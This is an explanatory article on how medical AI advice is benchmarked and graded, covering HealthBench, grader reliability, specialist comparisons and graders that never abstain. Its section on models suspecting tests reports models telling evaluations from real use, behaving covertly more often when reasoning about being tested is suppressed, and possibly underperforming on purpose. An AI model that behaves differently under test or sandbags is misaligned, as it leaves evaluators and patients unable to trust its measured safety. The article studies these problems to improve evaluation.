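HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to grade medical advice at scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused this grader to assess Google's AI summaries. It compared a sample of the grader's verdicts with doctors' and measured a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost the same as OpenAI had reported. At that level of agreement, many verdicts on single criteria are wrong. Those errors matter more when an evaluator is looking for one dangerous answer than in an average over 5,000 conversations.

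HealthBench also has a measure of the worst answer among several. The model answers each question *k* times, the evaluator keeps only the lowest score, and the result is the average of these lowest scores:

worst-at-*k* = (1/*N*) Σ min(*s*<sub>i1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>ik</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of questions and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the score of the *j*th answer to question *i*. Suppose one model always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. With five answers per question, the steady model's worst-case score is still 0.8, but the erratic model's is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, because it gets a 1 only when all five answers are good. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than average scores.

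This is closer to what the daughter needs to know, since she will get one answer and can't choose the best of five. But this measure doesn't further penalize a model for making the same dangerous mistake every time. The lowest score may also result from the grader marking an answer too harshly. The lowest-scoring answer isn't necessarily the most harmful, because an answer can lose many points for leaving out minor details. The worst-case score also falls as *k* rises, so two such scores are comparable only if *k* was the same.

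OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026 (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). It contains 525 tasks that doctors bring to ChatGPT, covering advice on patients, paperwork and medical research. At least three doctors worked on each rubric. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail. Tasks that were hard for OpenAI's recent models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the original pool of 15,079.

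The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores at release. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for doctors and 48.1 without it. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ranked its own models first, although it chose tasks that were hard for its models, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The doctors may have lost credit on the rubric by leaving out points that a colleague would take for granted, so their score doesn't mean that most of their advice was wrong.

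Because the tasks are unusually hard, the scores also don't show how often the product fails in ordinary use. For that, OpenAI separately reports that doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The other 0.4% is about 28 responses, and how much harm those could have done matters more to a hospital than the percentage.

An approval rule based on the average would be unreliable because the score depends on the grader and on how the test is run. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical system on the benchmark. It scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so with a pass mark of 65 it would have failed with the first grader and passed with the second. In an earlier version, scores rose by five points when the system received whole conversations instead of only the last message. *MeditronFO*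 (2026) found that changing the grader on the original HealthBench lowered scores on some kinds of criteria and raised them on others, so no single correction would make the results comparable.

An average can also rise while some patients get worse advice. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that one round of training raised a medical model's HealthBench Professional score from 50.3 to 60.1, but scores on a subset of the tasks fell by 25.2 points. If the developers chose that subset because its scores had fallen, chance exaggerates the drop. They still considered the drop serious enough to undo the training.

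The criteria contain some errors. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines. Of the 985 that concerned clinical matters, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. A model did most of the checking, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%, so some of the 28 may not be real contradictions. But if even half are, a few of a tested model's apparent failures will be answers that followed the guidelines.

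### Specialists and graders on real questions

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American doctors compare AI answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. The questions came from one week in June 2026 on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and compared them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

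The specialists preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. The three general models then graded the same pairs. They mostly ranked OpenEvidence first, as the specialists did, but ordered the other tools differently. Their grades were also overconfident, showing larger gaps between the tools than the specialists' grades did.

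Feng and colleagues measured agreement on the ranking with Kendall's tau:

τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of tools that the grader puts in the same order as the specialists do, and *D* is the number it reverses. Four tools make six pairs for each criterion, or 30 across the five criteria.

| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
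| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

GPT-5.5's ranking correlated negatively with the specialists' ranking, largely because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, which the specialists had ranked last on every criterion. Combining the three graders gave a worse result than using Gemini alone.

A ranking of four tools is limited evidence, and some of the reversed pairs may not be real mistakes. The specialists put Claude and Gemini less than one point apart on accuracy, so their order could be due to chance. The specialists also agreed only moderately with one another. The more robust finding is that the graders were useful for identifying the best tool. But a hospital that could not use OpenEvidence would have to choose among the other three, and the graders were least reliable at ranking those.

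OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although independent researchers analysed the results. Of the 12,000 doctors it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's advantage in accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from HealthBench. Feng and colleagues also cite a study in which 12 doctors graded answers to ChatGPT users' questions, and general models beat specialised tools. A tool may do best on the questions its own users ask. The OpenEvidence study also measured preference, not harm. Doctors typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which is enough time to see which answer is more useful but may be too little to find a wrong dose.

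### Graders that never decline to judge

A specialist who doesn't know whether an answer is safe can say so, and the evaluator can ask someone else. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model graders also say when they don't know. Five models filled the gaps in 3,800 German medical exam questions. Ten doctors and nine model graders then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge.

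The doctors abstained more as the questions got harder. The median doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. The two that agreed best with the doctors, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the doctors' consensus nearly as well as an individual doctor did (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71), but it differed from the consensus on about 12% of the answers that all ten doctors rated. It gave a definite verdict on every one, so it would not have flagged any doubtful cases for a hospital to send to a doctor.

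All nine graders were small or light models with little or no reasoning, so leading models may be better at choosing when to abstain. Abstaining more often isn't always an improvement. The two graders that abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, agreed least with the doctors. A useful grader abstains on the cases it would otherwise get wrong, but the study did not measure whether these graders did. An evaluator could encourage this by penalising wrong verdicts, as some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers.

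### When the model suspects a test

The arithmetic so far depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with patients. Models can now often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one conversation of each kind, a model rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families they tested, the newest model did best.

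A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. But *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers introduced such reasoning. A larger test doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails once in 10,000 questions when it suspects a test and once in 100 when it doesn't, asking it 30,000 questions while it suspects a test will only give a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

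The problem is probably worse for conduct than for knowledge. Suspecting a test won't help a model that has never learned about a drug interaction, but it might lead a model to do a tedious search of a patient's records that it would otherwise skip. Suspicion also distorts the results less if it is just as common in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that if the tasks make a model suspicious, the same tasks will do so after release, so the test can still be representative. Hospitals could therefore test with questions that resemble real ones as closely as possible, and keep checking answers once families are using the chatbot.

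### Compared with what

Few of the alternatives to a chatbot could pass these tests either. Wu and colleagues compare the models with an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, which could have done severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any model they tested. Doing better than no advice is a fair test for people who can't get a specialist's advice, but a very low bar for everyone else.

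They also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for the same kinds of cases, sometimes with GPT-5.4 and sometimes without AI. The doctors did better with the model, so a hospital that rejected it because it sometimes fails might be choosing the more harmful option. But even with its help, the doctors scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions the model had made. A benchmark score for the model alone therefore doesn't predict how well doctors will do with it.

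Automated tests can also support a decision to reject a system, which takes much less evidence than approving one. If a model gives severely harmful answers to 15 of 300 questions, its true rate of such answers is very likely above 3%, and the hospital can reject it without further testing. The case for rejection is usually stronger if the model detects that it is being tested, because a model that behaves more safely under test and still fails is unlikely to do better with patients. However, Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences, or may underperform on purpose.

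DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, planned their evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene students around this difference. Automated checks first remove graders that give unusable scores, disagree with stronger graders or favour their own model family, and then test whether the choice of coach depends on the grader. The checks revealed that some of one model's answers had been cut off, which was not apparent from the raw scores. In the last stage, which has not happened yet, experts will grade the answers without seeing the model graders' scores. The researchers therefore have a preferred model but no evidence from a dental hygienist that its advice is sound.
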